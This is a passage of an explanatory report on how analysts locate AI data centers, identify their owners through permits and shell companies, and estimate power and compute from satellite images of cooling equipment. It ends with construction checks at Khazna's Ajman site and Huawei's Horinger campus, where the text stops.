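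Epoch AI's researchers made their discoveries in New Albany while searching a business park in a well-known data center hotspot, and in Madison County they already knew both the county and the company. Neither case shows whether they could find a data center in a region where nobody suspected one. Software could in principle scan whole countries, but FAS regards automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, because it would need many example images and a reliable way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

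Data centers in converted buildings are especially hard to find. FAS limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and noted that smaller ones can occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial estates. Amazon plans to refit a former Delphi plant in Clinton, Mississippi, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Adds $12 Billion to Mississippi Data Centers*. Such a conversion needs little or no cleared land, which is what led Epoch AI to the buildings in Madison County. Amazon announced the Clinton project, but if a company kept a conversion quiet, outsiders would have little to notice until new cooling units or generators appeared.

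Meta took a different shortcut at its Prometheus campus, putting chips in weatherproof tents of about 125,000 square feet each. The campus also includes rented space and Meta's usual buildings. Epoch AI needed land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment to estimate the campus's capacity, 404 Media reported.

Permit records also have gaps, because each local government decides what to put online. *Data Center Development Applications*, from the City of Hayward, California, lists individual projects with their status and, for many, their capacity. Other places publish nothing, and rules vary even more between countries. Cleanview starts its entry for each campus from a public document, so its map partly reflects which officials post their records. A company can install equipment before it has a permit. Twenty gas turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 were already running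 when the company received the air permit it needed, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*.

### From a shell company to a chip owner

Permits and land deeds are often in the name of a subsidiary that exists only for the project. Cleanview gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which it identifies as Meta's without giving its evidence.

Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, linked Meta to J5 LLC, a company that proposed a data center in Piqua, Ohio. The city signed an NDA that barred officials from naming J5's owner. Reporters found that J5 had also registered in Nevada, where its annual filing gave an address at Meta's California headquarters. The manager it listed was identified in a 2021 securities filing as Facebook's deputy general counsel. Meta did not respond to a request for comment. The evidence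 that Meta owns J5 is still strong, because an unrelated developer would have no reason to use Meta's address and one of its senior lawyers.

A shared company officer is a weaker clue to ownership. The person who signed J5's registrations works for a firm that sets up companies for clients, and Hunterbrook found 78 companies that listed her as an officer. Six had links to data centers. Four of those were confirmed Meta subsidiaries, and the other two were J5 and Hatchbo LLC, which has rented 500 MW of power equipment. The shared officer doesn't establish that Hatchbo belongs to Meta, because an employee of such a firm can work for several clients. Hunterbrook wrote that nothing confirmed Meta's involvement.

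The evidence on DB Stu LLC, which proposed a data center in Mount Orab, Ohio, falls between these two. It was incorporated on the same day as a confirmed Meta subsidiary, its filings list an intermediary that also appears in filings for Meta projects, and its NDA is almost identical to J5's. One law firm working for two clients could explain some of these matches, but is less likely to explain all of them.

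Companies often confirm the owner eventually, which lets outsiders check such inferences. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, the city council approved "Project Cosmo" for Goat Systems LLC in November 2023, according to Baxtel. Construction began in early 2024. In May, Cowboy State Daily identified Meta as the company behind the project in *Work Underway on Multibillion Dollar Meta Data Center in Wyoming* (2024). Official statements did not name Meta until the company announced the project in July, eight months after the council's approval.

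Finding the parent company identifies who is behind a project, but not always who owns the chips. When Meta builds for itself, it normally owns the chips too, and Epoch AI lists it as both chip owner and user at Cheyenne. When a developer builds for a tenant, the tracker also has to identify the tenant. Cleanview lists a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, under the developer QTS with Meta's name in brackets, and Abilene under Crusoe with OpenAI's. Its data fields cover the developer, the tenant and the end user, but not the chip owner, which at Abilene is Oracle, according to Epoch AI.

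### Why the user often stays unknown

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider leaves few public traces at the site. It doesn't need an air permit or a land deed, and nothing outdoors changes when one customer replaces another. Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements for data centers are often secret, and that even when the user is known, the share of the site it uses may not be.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, as a "speculative" user of the site. Google clearly owns the chips because it builds and equips the site itself. DeepMind is a reasonable guess for the user because it develops Google's frontier models, but Google also runs other products on its chips and rents them to outside customers.

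Amazon's campuses are a cleaner comparison because they share a chip owner, a general design and, by Epoch AI's estimate, Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of New Carlisle without qualification. According to Cleanview, Amazon has said that it reserved all the power there for Anthropic. For the Madison County Mega Site and the second site in *Amazon Ridgeland*, Epoch AI marks Anthropic as a "speculative" user. Epoch AI's certainty differs because of what the companies have disclosed, and sharper images of the Mississippi buildings would not show who uses them.

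### What a wrong owner does to an estimate

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from the chip owner and the opening date, assuming that companies install chips about one quarter after buying them. A mistake about the owner therefore leads to a mistake in the estimate of computing capacity, even if the power estimate is right. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's figures for four sites, including those in its *Meta Cheyenne*.

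| Site | Chip owner | Estimated chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison County Mega Site | Amazon | Trainium2 | 284 | 214,000 | 754 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Omaha | Google | Several generations of Google's TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Cheyenne | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 152 | 173,000 | 1,138 |

If a tracker mistook the Madison County Mega Site for a Meta data center and applied the Cheyenne ratio, it would estimate 284 × 1,138, or about 323,000 H100e, which is 51% too high. Mistaking Cheyenne for an Amazon site would give 152 × 754, or about 115,000 H100e, which is 34% too low.

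Part of the gap between the two sites comes from the age of their chips, so these percentages overstate the owner's effect. At Omaha, where the owner doesn't change, Epoch AI's figures imply about 510 H100e per megawatt for the first building, which opened in 2024, and about 1,400 for the third, from 2026. A tracker that has the right owner but the wrong opening date can make an even larger error.

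The owner also affects the estimate of facility power. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for all other companies. A site with 284 MW of IT power would therefore have an estimated 341 MW of facility power if a hyperscaler owned it and 398 MW, or 17% more, if another company did.

Misidentifying a site's user doesn't change the site's total compute, but it credits that compute to the wrong AI company. Counting only New Carlisle, Anthropic has 818,000 H100e. Adding the two speculative sites in Mississippi, with 214,000 and 171,000, raises the figure by 47% to about 1.2 million. A comparison of Anthropic with its rivals based on these sites therefore depends on whether it includes the Mississippi compute, which Anthropic may not be using.

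## Estimating a site's power and computing capacity

After finding a site and identifying its chip owner, a tracker can estimate how much computing the site can do. Epoch AI usually estimates the site's IT power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then estimates how many chips that much power could run. If a company has disclosed its number of chips, Epoch AI can instead calculate the power from that number. It trusts this method more, but companies rarely disclose the number.

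### From cooling equipment to megawatts

A site that draws more power needs more cooling to remove the heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that his group first wants to know a site's power, and that cooling is a very useful clue to it.

An analyst first has to identify the type of cooling unit. An air-cooled chiller is a boxy machine with many small fans on top, which blow outside air over coils to remove heat. A cooling tower has fewer, much larger fans and removes heat by evaporating some of the water. Its fans are easy to count in a good satellite image. According to FAS, a chiller's fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. Video and thermal images from drones, which Epoch AI sometimes uses, can help identify the exact type.

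To convert a unit's appearance into megawatts, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It found strong statistical relationships between the heat a unit can remove and features that are visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Its chiller model uses the number of fans, and it has a separate model for cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power:

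- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than servers and network equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. The cooling capacity therefore has to be larger than the IT power, though it is smaller than the facility power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

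Suppose a building has 60 chillers and the model estimates each at 2 MW, for a total cooling capacity of 120 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 100 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 140 MW. Overlooking three chillers would lower both results by only 5%, so a small miscount matters much less than a wrong figure for each unit's capacity.

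Epoch AI based its default peak PUEs, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, partly on published averages. The Uptime Institute reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical colocation site. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The peak should be slightly higher than the average because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Sites that cool with air tend to have a higher peak PUE than sites that evaporate water, because air cooling is less efficient.

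An error in the assumed peak PUE affects an IT power estimate that starts from the power supply, but not one that starts from cooling equipment. A 300 MW connection implies 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, and 214 MW at 1.4.

### Checking the cooling model at Google Omaha

Epoch AI compared the cooling model with a government record for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

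A permit document gives the towers' combined water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers convert flow to cooling capacity with a standard unit, the cooling tower ton, which corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and to 4.396 kW of heat. The permit figure therefore converts as follows:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4.396 kW = about 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by 0.6%, a very good result for a model whose inputs were the number of fans and their measured width.

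The agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because the permit gives the flow of water through the towers, not the heat they remove. The conversion from flow to heat assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. Three gallons of water weigh about 25 pounds, so cooling three gallons a minute by 10 degrees removes about 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4.396 kW. If Google runs the towers with a larger or smaller temperature drop, they remove more or less heat than the nominal figure.

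The check also doesn't test the estimate of IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power for the building, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha. Its summary of the site doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can service some while the others run, or it may have sized the towers for the hottest days. The permit is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's capacity from its fans, but if 79 MW is right, applying the formula mechanically at Omaha would overstate the IT power by a factor of more than two.

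### Generators, substations and chip counts

Epoch AI compares the cooling estimate with other evidence where it can. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators listed in an air permit can help estimate the site's power. A permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a facility power of about 150 MW, and an IT power of 107 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

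At some sites, the backup generators have much less capacity than the site's peak load. Epoch AI finds this increasingly often at the largest AI data centers. A likely reason is that a power cut does less harm to some AI companies than to a bank or a hospital. A company can save its progress during training and resume later, so it may pay for backup for only part of the load. A site with its own gas turbines may also need fewer diesel generators. In these cases, an analyst who added up the generators' capacity would underestimate the site's power. The estimate can also be too high, because operators often buy spare generators in case some fail to start.

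A permit shows what a company planned when it applied, and the plan may have changed since. An image of installed cooling units shows what was on the site when it was taken, but gives only a rough estimate of the site's power.

The size of a site's substations provides another check on its power capacity. FAS tested this method at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the local utility had marked one planned substation as 150 MW. Another substation to the southeast looked about the same size, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI had requested a second 150 MW and that a substation was under construction to supply it, which is consistent with the inference. The utility also disclosed that the substation marked as 150 MW was supplying 142 MW. The other 8 MW of xAI's first 150 MW came from an older substation next door.

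A substation's size limits how much power a site can take from the grid, but a site with its own power plant can use more. At Colossus, for example, 12 gas turbines were visible in October 2025. A company may also build a substation long before it needs the full capacity, so the size of a new one may be a better guide to the power use of the finished campus than to that of the buildings already operating.

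Company statements are useful, but they often don't specify whether a figure is IT power or facility power. In April 2026 Oracle posted that 200 MW was "already operational" at Abilene, according to Epoch AI. If Oracle meant IT power, the figure is consistent with the first two buildings, which Epoch AI puts at 206 MW. If it meant facility power, 200 MW would support only about 143 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

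The best check is a known number of chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The server power per chip includes a chip's share of everything else in its server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead covers the rest of the site's IT equipment. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for a 72-chip rack.

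### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

Abilene offers more of this evidence than almost any other site. Epoch AI collected six figures for the site's power capacity, some reported directly and others that Epoch AI estimated from cooling equipment or chips. Expressed as facility power per building, they range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

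The highest of the six estimates is 37% above the lowest, and the chosen value is near the bottom of the range. The choice affects Abilene's rank on Epoch AI's list of sites. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a facility power of 190 MW would mean 136 MW of IT power per building, or about 1,090 MW for all eight, and Abilene would be the second-largest site, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle. Epoch AI's actual figure of 103 MW per building gives a total of 824 MW, which puts Abilene third.

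Later evidence favours the lower figure. On Oracle's earnings call in September 2026, an executive put six of the eight buildings at 618 MW, or 103 MW each. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that gives a facility power of 144 MW per building, 2% below Epoch AI's 147 MW. But Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building. The two companies were probably quoting the same design figure, so Oracle's statement confirms the site's design capacity but is not a second measurement.

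Substation capacity at Abilene is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building. The site has a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one. Together they could supply 1,200 MW, or 150 MW per building.

Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation large enough for the first two buildings, although the buildings' estimated facility power is 288 MW. Both figures can be right, because average use at 60 to 80% of capacity would be 173 to 230 MW and the campus also has gas turbines. But an analyst who took 200 MW as the buildings' peak demand would have underestimated it by almost a third.

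Epoch AI's estimate that the first building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips supports the same answer. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000 chips and by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives a server power of 1.81 kW per chip, or about 130 kW for a rack of 72, which is roughly what Nvidia's racks of that type draw.

The power figure also clears up an ambiguity in the chip count. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000. At Abilene, 100,000 chips in one building would need about 206 MW of IT power, twice what Crusoe and Oracle reported.

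### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has measured the cooling model's error in several ways. For each result, the table gives the range of true values that an estimate of 100 MW could represent.

| Basis | Error | True value if the estimate is 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' specifications | Up to a factor of 2 in either direction | 50 to 200 MW |
| Sites with another reference value | Estimates between 77% and 118% of that value | 85 to 130 MW |
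| Epoch AI's range for 80% of estimates | Within a factor of 1.4 | 71 to 140 MW |

The first range is so wide because a cooling unit's capacity varies. The same chiller removes more heat on a cool day than on a hot one, and an operator can run it at different water temperatures. FAS points out that a satellite image shows the fans but not their speed. Epoch AI has to assume typical operating conditions, and a site that departs from them could have half to twice the estimated capacity.

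Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's results with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

These comparisons probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using theoretical considerations and the same reference data. A model adjusted to fit certain sites will normally fit them better than it fits new ones. Some reference values are themselves estimates, so agreement with them doesn't prove that either figure is right. The comparison also leaves out the most secret sites, because a site has a reference value only if somebody disclosed something about it.

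The factor of 1.4 is therefore the most useful guide. It is wider than the range from the reference sites, as it should be for a site that was not used to fit the model. One estimate in five would still fall outside that range, or about 20 of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.67 of the true figure, so an estimate of 100 MW would mean 60 to 167 MW.

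The method can produce a wide range for one site. For the first Colossus site, FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates run from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW. A range this wide would also be consistent with many other capacities. Colossus is hard to estimate because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to apply a different model to each part of the site and add the results.

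### Microsoft's Fairwater site and Amazon's standard buildings

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error than any in the table. Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and used the tower model to estimate 1.5 GW. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow dry air over coils carrying hot fluid.

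The mistake inflated the estimate because a cooling tower uses evaporation, so its fans can remove much more heat than fans of the same size that only blow dry air. At Omaha, the tower model assigns about 15 MW to each 5.5-metre fan. Large fans look much the same from above on either type of equipment.

Epoch AI realised something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. This check works well for absurd results, but it would not catch a confusion that raised a 100 MW estimate to 150 MW, since many buildings could plausibly have either capacity. An error like that would show up only if a permit, a chip count or a company statement contradicted the estimate.

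Epoch AI does not apply the model to Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious outdoor fans to count or measure. For these sites, it has to rely on other evidence, such as generator permits and company statements.

This gap affects some very large sites, including New Carlisle. An error in that campus's permit data would be harder to notice than one at Abilene, because outsiders can't count its cooling units to check. If Amazon had installed generators for only part of the load, for example, an estimate from the permit would be too low, and nothing in the image would reveal the error.

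### From megawatts to chips

Once it has the IT power, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips and their combined speed:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Computing performance = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip
- H100e = computing performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maximum the manufacturer lists for the chip alone. Server overhead is the whole server's power divided by that of its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates this overhead from data sheets for Nvidia chips. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the server and IT overheads.

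The first Abilene building, for example, uses racks of chips that Nvidia rates at 1,200 watts each. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2.09 kW of IT power per chip, so the building's 103 MW could run about 49,300 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform 2.47 × 10²⁰ operations per second in total, or about 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists 127,000. The example shows that the formulas are consistent, but it doesn't test the 1.74, because Epoch AI took that figure from the specifications of the same Nvidia rack.

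The 1.74 figure is less certain for chips from Google and Amazon, whose servers have different designs. If the true figure for one of them were 2.0, the same power would run 13% fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates. An analyst can't correct this from outside, though a manufacturer's specifications for the full server would help.

Nvidia's data sheets normally give chip speeds "with sparsity", a feature that skips calculations involving zeros and doubles the stated number of operations. Epoch AI halves these figures because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use the feature. The H100's advertised 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second becomes 1.979 × 10¹⁵. An analyst who halved the H100's speed but not the newer chip's would double the estimate of a site's H100e. If the analyst also mistook a superchip's speed for a single chip's, the estimate would be four times too high.

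Peak 8-bit speed suits comparisons of training capacity because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Companies are more likely to use 4-bit numbers to run finished models, so two sites with equal H100e could differ in how many users they can serve.

### Inferring the type of chip

At most sites the type of chip is unknown, so Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter before the site opened. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200 chips. For a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mixture of Google's TPU v6e and v7 chips.

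The one-quarter delay is a simplification, and its effect depends on how fast chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how countries could check one another's AI work, puts the growth in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, citing Epoch AI's data. At that rate, misjudging the age of a site's chips by one quarter changes its estimated compute by about 12%. Misjudging it by a year changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the factor of 1.4 for power. Chips actually improve in steps, so a small dating error can change the estimate much more if the company switched to a new generation in that quarter.

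Estimating which chips a site holds can also become circular, because Epoch AI's dataset on chip owners draws on its research into individual data centers. Its figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's sites, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from Amazon's sites. Epoch AI therefore uses only the independent portions of the dataset for these estimates. This precaution is sound, but it leaves less evidence for Amazon and xAI, which own the two largest sites on the list.

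### Compute per megawatt at different sites

Dividing a site's H100e by its IT power shows how much computing capacity per unit of power depends on the type of chip. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, one site in China and one still under construction.

| Site | Chip owner | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, China | Huawei | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
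| New Carlisle | Amazon | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Mostly Nvidia | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Mostly Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Abilene | Oracle | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Shackelford (planned) | Oracle | Later generations | 1,400 | 3,623,000 | 2,588 |

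*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the power requirement of 5,000 H100s as about 6 MW. That is about 833 H100e per megawatt, close to New Carlisle's figure and well above Horinger's.

The four recent sites with mostly Nvidia chips differ by only 9% in H100e per megawatt, so an analyst who knows that a site has current Nvidia chips adds little error by guessing the exact model. Abilene's ratio is 2.6 times Horinger's. A 200 MW site would have about 247,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio and 95,000 at Horinger's.

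For most sites Epoch AI calculates H100e from IT power, so these ratios follow from the chips and overheads it assumes and are not measurements. An error in the power estimate leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the H100e estimate wrong by the same percentage. If New Carlisle's true IT power were 20% below the estimate, the corrected compute estimate would also be 20% lower.

Horinger, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, has a low ratio of computing capacity to power for two reasons. Its Ascend chips perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers the chip count to allow for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. If every rack were full and the IT power stayed at 170 MW, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, or roughly 630 per megawatt. On these figures, empty racks account for a factor of 1.3 in the gap with Abilene, and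 the chips for a factor of about 2.

The occupancy adjustment is one of the weaker steps. The 76% figure covers the whole Horinger New Area, which includes other data centers, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. Epoch AI applies no occupancy discount at Abilene, where it treats buildings as full once they are operational. That is reasonable for the six buildings Oracle has said it delivered, but Epoch AI only estimates that the last two are operational. Part of the estimated difference between the two sites therefore comes from Epoch AI's different assumptions about occupancy.

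Newer chips usually provide more compute per megawatt. Shackelford, a second Stargate site about 20 km from Abilene, has no IT power yet, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 2,588 H100e per megawatt there, about twice the figure at Abilene. The increase is even larger at Omaha, where every building has 79 MW. The first building, from 2024, has about 510 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's projections imply about 3,850 for the fourth, in early 2028, and 5,080 for the fifth, six months later. Images of five similar buildings with similar cooling towers would not show that the newest had ten times the compute of the oldest.

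Horinger is an exception to the trend. Its planned sixth building would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e, or 274 per megawatt. Epoch AI bases this projection on a report that the building can support 100,000 accelerator cards, the district's occupancy rate, and an assumption that the cards will be Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The projection is therefore considerably less certain than the figure for the buildings already in use.

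### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of AI compute, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS, they thought the number of chips, the type of chips and the power consumption were all difficult to determine from images. These quantities matter most for estimating compute, so the objection challenges the whole method.

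Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from images more precisely than its consumption. As the Omaha towers show, an analyst can read a cooling unit's capacity from an image, and four in five of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4. That is precise enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but not from a 130 MW one. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, and the number and size of the fans don't reveal where in that range a site is. FAS similarly recommends that analysts treat the results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use.

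Heim and Pilz are right that images don't directly show the type of chip. Only indirect clues, such as a company's usual building design, distinguish a building with Trainium chips from one with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI works out the type from purchases, announcements and dates. If a site's owner were unknown, assuming Huawei rather than Nvidia chips would by itself change the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of about 2, which is more than the usual error in estimating power.

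If the type of chip is known, dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips, with about the same percentage error as the power estimate. If the type is unknown, it may still be possible to estimate the number from images alone. FAS suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on could show the layout of the foundations, from which an analyst might work out how many rows of racks the building will hold. FAS did not test this on a site with a known number of racks, and the method would not identify the chips in them.

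Uncertainty about a site's power and its chips can combine to make the range of compute estimates wide. If Epoch AI's method puts a site at 200 MW, the true value may be between 143 and 280 MW. If the analyst also knows that the site has recent Nvidia chips, with 1,139 to 1,237 H100e per megawatt, its compute could be anywhere from 163,000 to 346,000 H100e. If the site could also resemble Horinger, with Huawei chips and some empty racks, the low end falls to 68,000 H100e, about a fifth of the high end. These are extreme combinations and most sites would be nearer the middle, but learning which chips a site holds and how full its racks are would narrow the range more than a sharper image would.

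The objection is therefore correct about images alone. Epoch AI's claim that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" refers to a method that also uses permits and hardware specifications. FAS defends satellite images for verifying construction and broadly estimating capacity, but it too concludes that they are ill-suited to measuring compute.

The errors reported so far come from sites whose owners weren't trying to mislead anyone about their cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that a state trying to do so could fairly easily hide the difference between the cooling of AI chips and that of ordinary servers. It argues that AI chips are not physically distinctive and that some powerful ones can use air cooling, as some H100s do. A factor of 1.4 would not apply to a site designed to defeat the model. The model already has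 no fans to count at Amazon's standard buildings, which lack them for ordinary engineering reasons.

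## Checking construction and operation against what was announced

A site's capacity matters only once its chips are running, and the date a company announces for that can be vague or wrong. Outsiders can check it by comparing images of the site from different dates. This works well for outdoor construction, but the start of operation is harder to date because it happens indoors.

### How a series of images dates a project

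The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists eight stages that an analyst can follow at a construction site: land clearing, data hall layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding (the outer walls), cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning (testing before use). Most of these are clearly visible outdoors. Cleared land appears as bare earth, a steel frame as a grid of thin lines, and a finished roof as a large pale rectangle. Commissioning changes very little that a camera can capture.

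Satellites rarely photograph a site on the day a construction stage ends, so analysts date the stage from the last image without a feature and the first image with it. If a building has no roof on March 1 and a complete one on March 31, the builders finished the roof between those dates, and a guess of March 16 is at most 15 days off. The frequency of the images therefore matters as much as their sharpness.

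Observers can also use an early stage of construction to roughly predict when later stages will happen. The sites in Epoch AI's database took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Cleared land alone therefore isn't enough to predict the year a site will open.

Land clearing is better evidence that a project will go ahead at all. SynMax sells satellite monitoring of construction and energy projects. Its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) identified 136 GW of projects with cleared land and found that only one had been cancelled, a 150 MW solar farm that made up about 0.1% of the capacity. This probably overstates how reliable land clearing is, because recent projects have had little time to fail and a project can stall without anyone cancelling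 it. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, for example, which Epoch AI took as a sign that it would finish later than planned.

### What free and paid images show

A new, free Sentinel-2 image is available about every five days if the sky is clear. A building of 100,000 square metres fills about 1,000 of its 10-metre pixels. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, the same building fills 400,000 pixels, and an analyst can make out foundations, steel and rows of generators.

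The prices below come from the price list of SkyFi (2025), a marketplace for satellite images. A customer can buy an existing image or order a new one, for which the operator points a satellite at the site. The smallest order is 5 square kilometres for an existing image and 25 for a new one.

| Image | What it shows | Existing image, smallest order | New image, smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | Land clearing, outlines of buildings, roofs | Free | Not for sale, but frequent |
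| 31 to 50 cm | Foundations, steel frames, substations, rows of generators | 5 × $8 = $40 | 25 × $12 = $300 |
| 16 to 30 cm | The above, plus the small fans on each cooling unit | 5 × $22.50 to $35 = $113 to $175 | 25 × $30 = $750 |

The investigative journalism group Bellingcat gives a similar range of $200 to $750 for a new image. Some buyers pay more. According to *Imagery Pricing* (2026), the reseller Land Info requires an order of at least 25 square kilometres, even for existing images from Vantor, one of the main satellite operators. Land Info also adds 80% to the price of 30 cm images in some areas of high demand. FAS puts the usual cost of a recent, sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

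These sums are small for one site but not for a whole database. Buying a new 30 cm image of each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list every month would cost 99 × 12 × $750, or about $890,000 a year. It is cheaper to watch the free images and buy a sharp one when something changes. Google Earth also has free sharp images, but the viewer can't choose the dates. Clouds can spoil any of these images, so a site in a rainy region may go weeks without a usable one.

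### Khazna's data center in Ajman

On October 15, 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a large developer in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The company said it had broken ground, would have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025 and would finish the project within 15 months. FAS checked these and later statements against images from May 2024 to November 2025.

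The claim to have broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it, which FAS read as disturbed earth. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road. The free Sentinel-2 image was enough to confirm that work had started, but not to show what was being built.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna stated in a press release that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations and the ground at the eastern end was still bare. Builders can do a lot in 18 days, so that image alone can't disprove the statement, but later images can. In late May and early June, builders were still covering the foundation's dark base layer with what was probably concrete. On August 22, four months after the press release, the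 steel was only nearing completion and part of the eastern foundation was still exposed.

FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as parts not yet on the site. The statement would then be true but useless for judging progress, since readers would take the phrase to mean the building's frame.

The announced opening date was also unrealistic. The third quarter of 2025 ended eleven and a half months after the announcement, which is less time than any site took in the range GlobeSt reported for Epoch AI's database. FAS says 18 to 30 months is normal from concept to commissioning. Khazna's two promises are also hard to reconcile, because 15 months from the announcement would be January 2026.

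In the April press release, Khazna moved the completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, about 26 months after the announcement and within the normal range. A free Sentinel-2 image from November 13, 2025, six weeks after the original deadline, shows substantial progress on the roof. Cladding, cooling and commissioning normally come after the roof, so the image was enough to show that the project had missed its first deadline. Anyone who relied on the original schedule would have counted the site's 100 MW about 15 months too early.

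FAS suggests that companies focus on marketing at the start of construction and give more realistic dates as a project advances. Ajman fits that explanation but can't show how common the pattern is, because FAS chose the site partly for its good public record.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

At Ajman the question was whether a building was finished. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI also tried to work out when each building began running. It had few official documents and relied mainly on seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and local announcements.

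Land clearing began in three zones on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI later found enough cooling equipment for AI chips in the west and south zones but not in the north one. It looked for three signs that a building with enough cooling was operating:

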